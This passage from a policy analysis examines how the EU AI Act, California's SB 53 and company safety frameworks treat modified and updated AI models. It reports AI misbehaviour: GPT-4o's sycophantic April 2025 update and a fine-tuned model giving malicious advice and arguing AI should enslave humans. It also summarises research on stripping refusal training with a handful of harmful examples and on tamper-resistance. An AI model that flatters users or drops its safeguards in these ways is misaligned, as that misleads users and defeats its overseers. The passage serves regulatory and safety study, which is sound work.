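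Harvey's legal model Tenet shows how much the fallback threshold depends on the status of the original model. Harvey used roughly 150 processors for two months. If these were H100s running as in the Commission's calculation, they performed about 4 × 10²³ operations. Suppose that Harvey could not estimate the training compute of Kimi K3, the model it modified. If Kimi K3 has systemic risk, Harvey used less than an eighth of the threshold amount. If Kimi K3 is an ordinary general-purpose model, the threshold is lower, and Harvey used more than eleven times that amount. Oddly, the same work could make Harvey a provider only if the original model is the less advanced kind, although the duties would also be lighter.

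The Commission lets modifiers estimate compute using any method they believe to be accurate within 30%, as long as they document their assumptions. (The draft presumed approximations to be valid if they changed the result by less than 5%.) Because the criterion compares two estimates, errors can compound. If a modifier overestimates the original compute and underestimates its own, by 30% each, a modification that really used 60% of the original compute would appear to have used about 32%, just below the one-third threshold. The margin is meant for honest uncertainty, but a regulator would find it hard to prove that a modifier had skewed its estimates on purpose.

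### Who is responsible below the line

Most modifiers never become providers, and the Commission does not state who must keep a model's documentation accurate after a modifier changes it. Orrick infers that the original provider remains responsible, but the Act does not require modifiers to tell that provider what they changed. Orrick suggests that providers use contracts to require reports on modifications, reserve a right to audit them and recover any resulting fines.

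Contracts work less well for open-weight models, which anyone can download. To qualify for the Act's open-source exemptions, a provider must let people modify and redistribute its model freely, with only limited conditions such as attribution and proportionate safety restrictions. If the provider required users to report every fine-tune, it might lose the exemptions.

Orrick also sees a possible exception, based on the EU's general guide to product rules, for a company that sells a modified model under its own name. This would make many more modifiers count as providers, including Harvey. It is hard to reconcile with the guidelines, under which a modifier becomes a provider only if it changes the model significantly.

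Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, propose combining a compute threshold with "consequence scanning", in which the modifier checks whether its changes introduce or increase a risk. They also recommend a database of models and modifications, and joint testing of the original and modified versions to help trace a fault to the company that caused it. The database would make chains of small modifications easier to follow. Consequence scanning could catch a dangerous fine-tune that uses little compute, but it would take every modifier some time and rely on modifiers to judge their own work.

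### Cursor's Composer models

In July 2025, the Commission wrote that few modifications might currently meet the criterion, but it gave no estimate of how many modifiers would qualify. It called the criterion "primarily forward-looking" because it expected modifiers to use more compute over time. There were already many models to modify, and The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* cites a count by the research group Epoch AI of at least 201 models above 10²³ FLOP and another 126 that may be.

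At least one company has probably crossed the one-third threshold since then. Cursor, an American company that makes AI tools for programmers, released the model Composer 2 in March 2026. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company started with Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.5, trained it further on a large dataset of mostly code, and then used reinforcement learning on simulated programming tasks.

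*Cursor Admits New AI Coding Model Is Built on Moonshot's Kimi* (techbird365, 2026) reports that Lee Robinson, a Cursor employee, wrote that only about a quarter of the compute spent on the final model came from the base. If so, Cursor used about three times the base model's original compute, or nine times the EU's one-third threshold. *Model Drop* (handyai, 2026) reports that Cursor's own training accounted for 85% of the total compute for Composer 2.5, which was released in May 2026 and built on the same version of Kimi K2.5. At that share, Cursor used nearly six times the original compute.

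Robinson's figure is a rough one from social media, and The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reports it as a share of pretraining rather than of all compute. Cursor may also have included reinforcement learning attempts that the Commission would not count. But the compute that counts would have to be one-ninth of what his figure implies to bring Composer 2 down to the one-third threshold.

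Cursor might argue instead that Composer is too specialised to be a general-purpose model. The AI Office's draft offered some support for this by giving a model trained only on code as an example that might fall outside the rules. The Commission dropped that example from the final guidelines and specified that text includes code. Cursor would also have to show that Composer had lost most of its other abilities, since it started as a general-purpose model.

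If Cursor is a provider, it must at least publish a summary of the data it added. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* lists the additional training data for Composer 2.5 as undisclosed.

Cursor might also have systemic-risk duties. If Kimi K2.5 accounts for a quarter of Composer 2's training compute, the total exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP as long as training Kimi K2.5 took more than 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Kimi K2.5 uses 32 billion of its parameters for each token, so its training would reach that amount at about 13 trillion tokens, fewer than in the 8-billion-parameter example.

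### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It asked providers of models with systemic risk additional questions about their risk duties. It has also opened a complaint tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on other providers' models, which might alert it to undeclared modifications.

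No public case against a downstream modifier appears to have followed, and neither Cursor nor the Commission appears to have announced whether Cursor counts as a provider. The AI Office may still have considered the question without saying so publicly. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the office prefers technical discussions with companies and expects to use its formal powers when those are not enough.

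The one-third criterion appears unchanged. CADE describes a newer AI Office FAQ under which a modifier's duties may depend on how much it changed the model and how much operational control it has over the resulting system. These factors are broader than a compute ratio, but they do not replace it with another threshold.

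## Updates made by the original developer

The one-third compute rule applies only when someone other than the original provider modifies a model. When the original provider changes its own model, the European Commission treats the result as the same model, however much compute the change takes.

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run, which builds the model's general abilities from a large amount of data. Any later work on the model by the provider, or by someone acting on its behalf, is part of the same lifecycle, before or after release. The Commission defines the lifecycle broadly because providers develop models through overlapping steps, such as quantisation and merging weights, which make it hard to tell one model from the next.

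Who makes a change can matter more than how large it is. Cursor probably became the provider of a new model when it trained Composer 2. If Moonshot had done the same training itself, the original and the retrained version would still count as one model under EU law.

The difference is justified because an outsider's changes may leave nobody clearly responsible for the result, whereas the original provider has duties that last for the model's whole lifecycle. It must keep its documentation up to date and continue to apply its copyright policy. If the model has systemic risk, the provider must also keep assessing and reducing that risk, doing so more thoroughly at regular intervals and before key decisions.

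The original provider's later training also counts towards the model's total compute. An outsider that adds 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to a model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP stays below the one-third threshold. If the original provider made the same update, the model would pass the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold for systemic risk, and the provider would have to notify the Commission.

The lifecycle rule may oddly favour older models. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, providers of models placed on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Since an update does not create a new model, a provider could presumably keep improving a model from 2024 until that deadline without meeting duties that already apply to newer competing models.

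### Reassessment under the Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary set of commitments that providers can use to show they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter covers models with systemic risk. Before releasing such a model, a company that has signed must send the AI Office a Model Report that explains why the risks are acceptable and what could make them unacceptable.

Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the company must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification has been "materially undermined". The chapter gives these examples:

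- One of the conditions that the company listed in its report has come about.
- The model's capabilities, propensities or affordances (the tools and access it has) have changed materially, perhaps through further training or more computing power during use.
- People are using the model, or building it into other systems, in a materially different way.
- The model or a similar one has been involved in a serious incident or a near miss.
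- New evidence or better test methods suggest that the earlier assessment was materially inaccurate.

If the company deliberately causes the change, it must finish a full risk assessment before releasing the changed model. It has to identify the systemic risks, test for each, decide whether they are acceptable and add safeguards if they are not. It can reuse any part of an earlier assessment that is still valid. In other cases, such as an incident, it has a "reasonable" time to respond.

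These triggers are closer to the purpose of a safety assessment than a compute ratio is. A change to a model's propensities can require reassessment even if it takes little compute, and so can a new tool that leaves the weights unchanged. But the Commission sets no numerical threshold for "material", and the company makes the first judgement about its own update, which it has an incentive to call minor. The chapter suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations, which is a long delay for a company that updates its model every month.

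For each of its most capable models, a company must send an updated report at least every six months unless the model has not changed, a more capable one is due within a month, or the model qualifies as similarly safe to one already assessed. This deadline limits how long the company can keep calling its changes minor. A series of small updates can change a model a great deal even if none is a major shift, and the company has to compare the model with the version in its last report rather than with last week's version. During drafting, industry objected that fixed intervals would produce redundant paperwork and wanted updates only after major shifts in risk. That would have saved some work but could have missed the combined effect of small updates.

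Between full assessments, companies must run lighter tests, which can be automated. Each company chooses when to run them, for instance after a set amount of time or training compute, and has to justify its choice.

### Models that are similarly safe

A company can skip some of the work if it shows that a model is no riskier than a "safe reference model". The reference model must have been through a full assessment or been on the market before the Code was published in July 2025. The company must also know enough about the reference model and have no reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

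The company then compares the two models separately for each systemic risk. It must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause the harm. The new model must also score no higher on quick benchmarks of general and risk-specific capabilities, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk. There must also be no known difference in capabilities, propensities or safeguards that could foreseeably raise the risk materially.

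If the model passes, the company does not have to arrange independent outside testing for that risk or give outside researchers free access to study it. A model that passes for every identified risk is also exempt from the six-month updates. The company still has to do its own assessment of the model and justify the comparison to the AI Office.

This is the nearest AI equivalent to a set of similar nanoforms, since the company has to show that one assessment can cover several versions. It must measure capabilities with benchmarks, but the criteria cover only "known" differences in propensities. A company that has never tested whether its model flatters users has no known difference in flattery. EPA's reporting rule has a similar weakness, because a manufacturer that has not measured its particles may have nothing to report.

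Small increases can also accumulate. Once an updated model has had its own assessment, it can apparently serve as the reference for the next update. If ten updates in a row each raised a hacking score by two percentage points, and the company dismissed each increase as minor, the last model would score 20 points higher than the original. The European Commission requires a margin for measurement error but does not require a comparison with the original model.

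### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to "frontier models", which are those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) counts toward this total the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" by the developer. An update can therefore bring a model under the law. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10²⁵ operations on pre-training and 1.5 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning, for a total of 9.5 × 10²⁵. The model is just below the threshold, but a later update using another 10²⁵ operations would raise the total to 1.05 × 10²⁶ and make it a frontier model.

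The law covers developers that have used, or intend to use, enough computing power to train a frontier model. Unlike the vetoed SB 1047, it has no separate compute threshold for modified versions. It would therefore probably not cover a company that slightly fine-tunes another developer's frontier model.

A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". The report includes basic facts such as the release date, intended uses and any restrictions on use. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. Developers can include all this in a system card, the document AI companies customarily publish about a model's abilities and safety tests.

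The law does not define "substantially modified", but it requires large developers to publish a safety framework that includes how they decide when a model has changed enough to need a new report. They must follow the framework, and the state's Attorney General can seek civil penalties if they don't. A developer can change its criterion, but it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days of any material change to the framework.

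Letting developers write the definition has some merit, because they know which changes affect their models and can revise a bad criterion faster than a legislature can. But a developer can also define the term so narrowly that few updates qualify. Smaller frontier developers have even less guidance. They must also report on substantially modified models, but they don't have to publish a framework, so they don't have to disclose how they interpret "substantially modified."

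The legislature could have used the definition in AB 2013, an earlier California law on disclosing training data. That law treats a new version or other update as a substantial modification if it materially changes a system's functionality or performance, including through fine-tuning. A court might look to that definition, although AB 2013 has a different purpose. The National Law Review notes that the California Department of Technology must review SB 53's definitions every year and may recommend changes. That review could be an opportunity to propose a definition of "substantially modified".

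Even under a clear definition, an update would only trigger disclosure. The law requires developers to summarise the risk assessments their own frameworks require, but does not prescribe any tests for an update. A California Assembly committee analysis described the bill as "very light-touch" and focused on transparency.

### When companies retest their models

The first company safety policies used compute as a trigger for retesting models. In 2023, Anthropic planned to retest after every fourfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms), and OpenAI after every twofold increase. Google DeepMind chose sixfold in 2024. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also planned to retest about every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning, which can add up without using much compute.

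Like the EU's one-third ratio, these numbers were easy to check but had little evidence behind them. The companies have since relied more on judgement. Anthropic's October 2024 policy required a comprehensive assessment when a model was notably more capable than the last one assessed. This meant a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. In August 2025, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.1 had not reached this threshold relative to Claude Opus 4, but tested it anyway.

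Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Version 3.0, released in February 2026, changed the approach. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says the company publishes Risk Reports on its models' current capabilities, threats and safeguards. Its recommendations for the industry say that a developer might provide one analysis for a broad category of models instead of a new one for each release.

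A periodic report on all of a company's models avoids arguments about whether a particular release is new, but the interval between reports then matters. When Anthropic introduced the reports, it planned to publish one every three to six months. The policy itself changes more often. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, was the fifth version since February.

That policy is voluntary. Anthropic uses a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, to comply with SB 53. The company has also called for a federal law under which developers would update system cards "if models are substantially modified", but neither the proposal nor SB 53 defines that phrase.

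OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to cover both SB 53 and the EU Code, largely follows the Code's triggers but is narrower in places. Its examples of reasons to update a Model Report include a material change in capabilities through further training, but not a change in propensities. OpenAI also plans to skip a six-month update if capabilities "have not materially changed", whereas the Code allows this only if capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed at all. The framework's examples are not exhaustive, so OpenAI could still update a report because of a change in propensities, but the framework would not clearly require it to.

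The framework also lacks a test for when a model is "substantially modified", even though SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they decide this. In the closest passage, OpenAI says it "may from time to time" run lighter tests, for example when it releases an updated model. OpenAI might argue that this passage and its older Preparedness Framework together describe its method. That argument would be weak, because saying that it may run tests does not explain which updates need a public report.

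Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework requires a risk assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model. Later versions need another assessment if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better. This is a sensible test for hacking or weapons knowledge, but it could miss a version that behaves worse than its predecessor without being more capable.

A release in February 2026 shows why companies cannot simply rely on a predecessor's results. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that its chief executive, Sam Altman, described as the first to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework (Fortune, 2026). A watchdog group alleged that the release violated SB 53, and OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. Whether or not the release violated the law, OpenAI would have put the model in too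 low a category if it had relied on cybersecurity results for an earlier one.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model was noticeably sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. It also encouraged impulsive decisions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April and published a detailed explanation in early May.

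The update combined several changes meant to make better use of feedback, memory and recent data. One change added a reward signal (a score for the model's answers during reinforcement learning) based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Such a signal can favour flattery, because people often like being agreed with. OpenAI concluded that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

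Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated evaluations and safety checks, and compared the old and new versions with a small share of users, who seemed to like the new one. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But OpenAI had no evaluation that specifically measured sycophancy, and it released the update because of the favourable results.

Neither the EU duties nor SB 53 applied in April 2025. The table outlines what would have happened if the rules and policies described above had covered the update.

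| Trigger | Would it have required reassessment? |
|---|---|
| EU guidelines, new model | No, because OpenAI was updating its own model |
| EU Code, material change in propensities | Possibly, if OpenAI had recognised the change and connected it to a systemic risk |
| EU Code, six-month update | Eventually, but not necessarily before release |
| SB 53, "substantially modified" | Uncertain, because it depends on OpenAI's own criterion and the model's undisclosed training compute |
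| Anthropic's 2024 policy, six months of fine-tuning | Probably, but mainly for catastrophic capabilities |
| OpenAI's 2026 framework | Not clearly, because its examples concern capabilities, use and incidents |
| Google DeepMind's 2025 framework | Probably not, unless the update also made the model materially more capable |

The Code comes closest because it mentions propensities, but it requires an update only if the change undermines the company's case that systemic risks are acceptable. Sycophancy is not one of the four risks that every signatory must assess. The closest of the four is harmful manipulation, which the European Commission describes as "strategic distortion" of people's behaviour or beliefs, but GPT-4o's flattery was an unintended result of training. Companies must also consider other risks, including those to public mental health. A careful company might have counted sycophancy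 among these, since hundreds of millions of people used ChatGPT.

SB 53 fits the case less well. Its assessments concern catastrophic risks, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. If OpenAI had treated the update as a substantial modification, it could have published a complete report without mentioning flattery.

The update might even have qualified for the lighter path for similarly safe models. OpenAI had not measured sycophancy, so if the update's benchmark scores had barely changed, the company could have argued that it knew of no difference in propensities that would materially raise a systemic risk. Its expert testers' doubts should have made that argument harder to make, but those doubts were impressions rather than test results.

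A stricter trigger would not have been enough, because OpenAI tested this update and the tests did not cover what went wrong. Repeating every catastrophic-risk evaluation would have taken weeks and probably produced reassuring results. Open-ended testing, which the Code requires in a full assessment, would have had a better chance of preventing the problem, provided OpenAI let the testers' concerns delay the release. OpenAI later said it would treat problems such as sycophancy and deception as reasons to block a launch, even when other measurements look good.

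Monitoring after release worked better. Users noticed the problem almost immediately, and OpenAI started to withdraw the update within about three days. The Code would have required OpenAI to look for reports of such problems and to reassess the model after a serious incident or near miss. But OpenAI could withdraw the update only because it ran the model on its own servers. It could not have recalled an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

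### Version names

By its own count, OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness after May 2024, but it kept the same name throughout. The original safety documentation therefore described a model that behaved differently from the one in ChatGPT in April 2025.

Under EU law, a company can do little to change its obligations by renaming a model. A model's lifecycle depends on its pre-training run, so calling an update "version 6" does not make it a new model. A company also cannot avoid assessing a risky variant by giving it a separate name, because the Code treats fine-tuned versions and versions with different tools or safeguards as versions of the same model. The assessment must cover the most advanced versions, including those with few or no safeguards, and any version in wide use. However, outsiders usually cannot tell whether a release came from a new pre-training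 run, so they have to rely on the company's word.

Names could matter more under SB 53, which always requires a transparency report for a new frontier model but requires one for an updated model only if the developer considers it substantially modified. A developer that wants to avoid publishing a report therefore has a reason to keep the old name and describe the changes as minor. Keeping the name would not settle whether the law requires a report, but it would make a missing report harder for the public to notice. Version numbers are also a poor guide to risk, since GPT-5.3-Codex moved into a higher cybersecurity category when only the number after the decimal point changed.

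A partial remedy would be to require a public identifier for every released set of weights, with a short note on what the developer changed and which earlier test results it still relies on. The Code already requires version numbers and a log of changes in updated Model Reports, but those reports go to the AI Office, and companies publish summaries only when necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Public identifiers would require little work and no new tests, and they would at least let researchers notice that a model had changed and test it themselves.

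## Small fine-tunes that change dangerous behaviour

A compute threshold is a sensible trigger only if larger modifications tend to change a model's risk more than smaller ones. Experiments since 2023 suggest this is roughly true when a developer adds a new capability, but not when someone removes a safeguard.

The safeguard in most of these experiments is refusal training, which trains a model to decline harmful requests but usually leaves the knowledge needed to answer them in the weights. A modifier who undoes this training changes the model's propensities and gains access to capabilities it already had.

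### Ten training examples

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two models that normally refused harmful requests. They used OpenAI's fine-tuning service for GPT-3.5 Turbo and the open weights for Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat. They gave each model 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories, including malware and fraud, and had GPT-4 score the answers from 1 to 5. The table shows how fine-tuning changed the share of answers that received the most harmful score.

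| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% to 88.8% | 0.3% to 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% to 91.8% | 0.3% to 80.0% |
| 10 examples that encourage obedience, none of them harmful | 0% to 87.3% | 0% to 68.2% |
| Alpaca, a common set of ordinary instructions | 5.5% to 31.8% | 0.3% to 16.1% |
| Dolly, a similar set | 4.5% to 23.9% | 0.6% to 12.1% |

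Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on the ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20. Using ten times as many raised the rate of harmful answers by only three percentage points. Training on Alpaca, which contains tens of thousands of examples, took far more compute but weakened the model's safety much less. Longer training on Alpaca did not necessarily make the models more harmful, probably because overfitting also lowered the quality of their answers to harmful requests.

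The Alpaca and Dolly results pose a different problem for regulators. A company that fine-tunes a model on ordinary data may unintentionally weaken the model's safeguards and may not notice.

Newer models are no more resistant. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models with up to about 8 billion parameters against nine kinds of tampering. For each combination of model and tampering method, they tried 40 set-ups and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than 10%. They rated answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 by how fully and convincingly the model complied, and pushed every model above 0.74. In a smaller experiment, 64 harmful examples were enough to raise a 70-billion-parameter model's score to 0.93.

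The 10% limit matters because crude tampering can ruin a model's abilities, and a model that complies with every request but gets most of them wrong is not very dangerous. Without the limit, one model's accuracy on the knowledge test fell from 59% to 18%.

### Narrow training, broad misbehaviour

Fine-tuning can also change behaviour unrelated to the training data. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws without mentioning them. The fine-tuned model sometimes gave malicious advice or argued that AI should enslave humans, even in conversations that did not involve code. It gave misaligned answers to a selected set of questions about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none. It still refused most harmful requests, so a test of refusals alone would probably have missed the change.

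The researchers also ran a version in which the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The broad misbehaviour largely disappeared, although the model had learned to write the same flawed code from the same number of examples. The two fine-tunes would fall on the same side of a threshold based on the amount of data or compute.

Later studies have looked at what controls the effect. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports an experiment that varied the rank used in low-rank adaptation, which sets how many numbers the developer trains. In a 32-billion-parameter model, raising the rank cut the share of misaligned answers in coherent prose from 15.8% to 3.1%, so the smaller modifications caused more broad misalignment. This may be because a higher-rank fine-tune can learn the narrow coding habit precisely, whereas a low-rank one shifts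 the model's general character. Smaller versions of the model did not show this pattern, so it seems specific to the 32-billion-parameter model and is not evidence that small modifications are usually worse.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the misbehaviour varies from question to question. The model's internal activity before the narrow fine-tuning helped predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. This is early work, but it suggests that regulators might learn more from the original model and the training data than from the amount of training.

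These fine-tunes are also cheap. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), each run took about 20 to 75 minutes on one processor, which would cost at most $2.50 at $2 an hour.

### Adding a dangerous capability

Before releasing the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how much more capable a determined attacker could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker who had skilled staff and a computing budget of perhaps several million dollars, but who could not train such a model from scratch.

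Removing the refusals was the easy part. Extra training brought the refusal rate close to 0% while preserving the model's general capabilities.

The biology training used specialist data and practice with a web browser, and scores rose substantially on many tests. On one set of questions about biological threats, the released model scored about 0% because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version exceeded the expert baseline of about 20%. But the researchers attribute most of the improvement in biology to browsing and to the model no longer refusing. The fine-tuned model still fell short of experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, even after training aimed at that skill.

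In cybersecurity, the original model had never refused the test tasks, so refusals were not hiding any ability. Fine-tuning produced gains within the margin of error, and other methods added no more than four percentage points. The model failed every simulated network attack unless it received hints.

The fine-tuned model beat OpenAI's o3 by one point on one of the company's biology tests and did worse on the others. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that the fine-tuned model had not reached the "High" risk category in either field.

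This is useful evidence, though OpenAI was assessing its own product and had a commercial interest in releasing it. The researchers acknowledge that their training sets were small and that better software around the model might have raised its scores. The model had already had extensive reinforcement learning, so it may have had less to gain from further training than a less thoroughly trained model.

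Adding a capability usually takes more compute than removing a safeguard, but it can still take far less than a third of the compute used in the original training. Williams and colleagues cite a study of techniques for improving finished models. Most of the techniques raised benchmark scores by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. Harvey's legal model Tenet also improved a great deal with modest training.

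Some models have few safeguards to remove. When British and American government institutes tested Kimi K3, it helped develop exploits (code that takes advantage of software flaws) and carry out offensive cyber operations without refusing, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. A fine-tune that removed K3's refusals in this area would have changed its behaviour very little.

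### Safeguards that resist fine-tuning

A small fine-tune would matter less if developers could make safeguards hard to remove. Researchers have proposed dozens of methods for doing this. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), the developers of these methods often report that a safeguard withstands fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but the best ones last only several hundred training steps when other researchers attack them. Even a safeguard that lasted thousands of steps might not deter anyone, because an attack of that length can take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

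None of the defences that Hossain and colleagues tested withstood full-strength tampering. One reduced the worst harmfulness score of an 8-billion-parameter model by 0.12, but it also lowered the model's score on the knowledge test from 45% to about 18%, a loss few developers would accept.

Defences did better against a weaker attack with at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data. In the best case, a defence tuned against this attack lowered the harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07, but with the same method another model still scored 0.41. Such defences might protect a careless modifier whose dataset is ordinary except for a few harmful examples, but they would not stop someone who wanted to remove the safeguards.

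### Removing data before training

A developer can instead try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model by filtering its training data. Casper and colleagues conclude that this works best when developers remove material on a whole scientific field. Removing toxic text or examples of harmful requests gives less durable protection, perhaps because a model can learn a tone or a habit of complying with requests from little training.

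O'Brien and colleagues (2025) removed material related to biological threats from the training data before training their models. The filtering used less than 1% of the compute needed for training, and the models resisted thousands of steps of fine-tuning. But the filter also discarded many harmless documents, and a model could still answer questions about biological threats if someone gave it a textbook or paper with the answers. A modifier could therefore restore some of the missing ability by adding a search tool, without changing the weights.

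OpenAI's results were less encouraging. It filtered harmful content from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the data from several biology datasets, but the model still did about as well on biology as the company's o4-mini, which was trained without that reduction. Half of a large dataset may be enough to learn from, so this doesn't show that filtering fails in general.

Moonshot tried something similar for hacking. In October 2026 it announced that it had curbed the offensive cyber abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro, as AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws:

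| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the data cuts | 90.5% |

Removing the data prevented only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. Much of the rest may have come from better general programming skills, which are hard to separate from hacking. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that the new model has the same base as K3 and that the main difference is substantially more reinforcement learning. If so, the cuts affected only the later training and left in place whatever K3 had already learned about hacking. The test doesn't show how much fine-tuning would recover the missing 9.5 percentage points.

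K3.1 Pro's large capability gain took a lot of additional training, but the EU's one-third rule does not cover Moonshot's updates to its own model.

### What this means for compute thresholds

If each of Qi's ten harmful examples had 500 tokens, training on them five times would use 25,000 tokens. The 8-billion-parameter model in the earlier EU example would have to be trained on 5 trillion tokens to reach the one-third threshold, 200 million times as many.

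Lowering the threshold would not solve this, because a threshold low enough to include a ten-example fine-tune would include practically every other fine-tune too. As the threshold was lowered, it would also cover the Alpaca fine-tune long before the more harmful ten-example one.

Compute is a better guide to serious attempts to add capabilities. At $2 per processor-hour, $1 million would buy about 9 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly 27 times the EU's fallback threshold for an ordinary general-purpose model. However, the gpt-oss study suggests that an attacker could spend heavily and gain little beyond what they would get from removing the refusals and adding a browser.

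A more promising approach is for the developer to assess the original model as if its safeguards had been removed. If the risk is acceptable without them, the assessment already covers a model whose modifier has only removed the safeguards, and nobody needs to repeat it. A compute threshold would then only have to identify modifications that add capabilities, which it does somewhat better than it identifies the removal of safeguards. This approach would still miss capability gains that take little compute. It would also miss emergent misalignment, because an assessment of the original model cannot cover a harmful tendency that later training creates.

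Developers rarely publish adversarial fine-tuning tests. Casper and colleagues know of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer reported such tests before release.

### The case for regulating modifiers

Williams and colleagues weigh direct duties on modifiers against duties on the original developer to anticipate modifications. With direct duties, a regulator could act against the company that made a model more dangerous, without going through the original developer. Well-meaning modifiers would know what the law required of them. Even a simple registration requirement would help regulators learn who was modifying models and how.

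Direct duties would also block an obvious way to avoid the law. If the law barred only original developers from training on certain data, a developer could set up a subsidiary to do the training.

The main objection to a broad rule is the number of people and organisations that modify models. When Williams and colleagues were writing, the model-sharing site Hugging Face hosted more than 900,000 models, many of them apparently modified versions of others. The number of organisations using Microsoft's service for using and adapting OpenAI's models grew from over 1,000 in early 2023 to over 18,000 by the end of that year. Most of these organisations were presumably doing nothing dangerous, but all of them would have to check whether a broad rule applied to them.

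A $500 safety test would cost 200 times as much as a fine-tune that takes 75 minutes on one processor. Large companies could afford this more easily than small ones, some of which might give up or ignore the rules. Modifiers may also know too little about the original model to identify a risk, or have too little access to fix it. People who remove safeguards to cause harm are unlikely to register.

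Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few verifiable cases of harm from modified models, partly because it is difficult to prove that a modification caused the harm. The evidence is stronger for image models. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for producing synthetic child sexual abuse material. For text models, CTC Sentinel (2026), a counter-terrorism journal, describes a pilot test that found almost no guardrails on open-weight models modified to remove their refusals. The test shows that such models exist and comply with dangerous requests, but not how often people use them to cause harm.

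### The case for regulating original developers

Original developers are far fewer than modifiers and generally have more money and expertise. Many already restrict fine-tuning, monitor customers or allow a safety margin when they assess capabilities. A legal duty would require these practices of developers that neglect them, without bringing thousands of modifiers under the law.

A developer that keeps its weights private can add safe examples to customers' fine-tuning data and screen that data for harmful ones. When Qi and colleagues mixed 100 examples of safe behaviour into the 100 harmful ones, the share of answers with the most harmful score fell from 91.8% to 23.0%, still far above the original model's 1.8%. Screening was less effective. OpenAI's system at the time let through all 100 harmful examples, and none of the tools the researchers tried flagged the ten obedience examples.

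Most of these controls are impractical once a developer has published the weights. Even with a closed model, no developer can foresee every modification. Strict liability for what customers do might also lead developers to forbid useful modifications or keep extensive records of customers' activity.

Williams and colleagues recommend starting with voluntary guidance and making any duties on original developers cover foreseeable modifications. They would add duties for a small group of modifiers only if these measures proved insufficient. The experiments support starting with original developers, because refusals are so easy to remove that a developer can reasonably expect someone to remove them. The case for waiting to regulate modifiers is weaker where the harm is already well documented, as it is for image models.

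### A narrower test for modifiers

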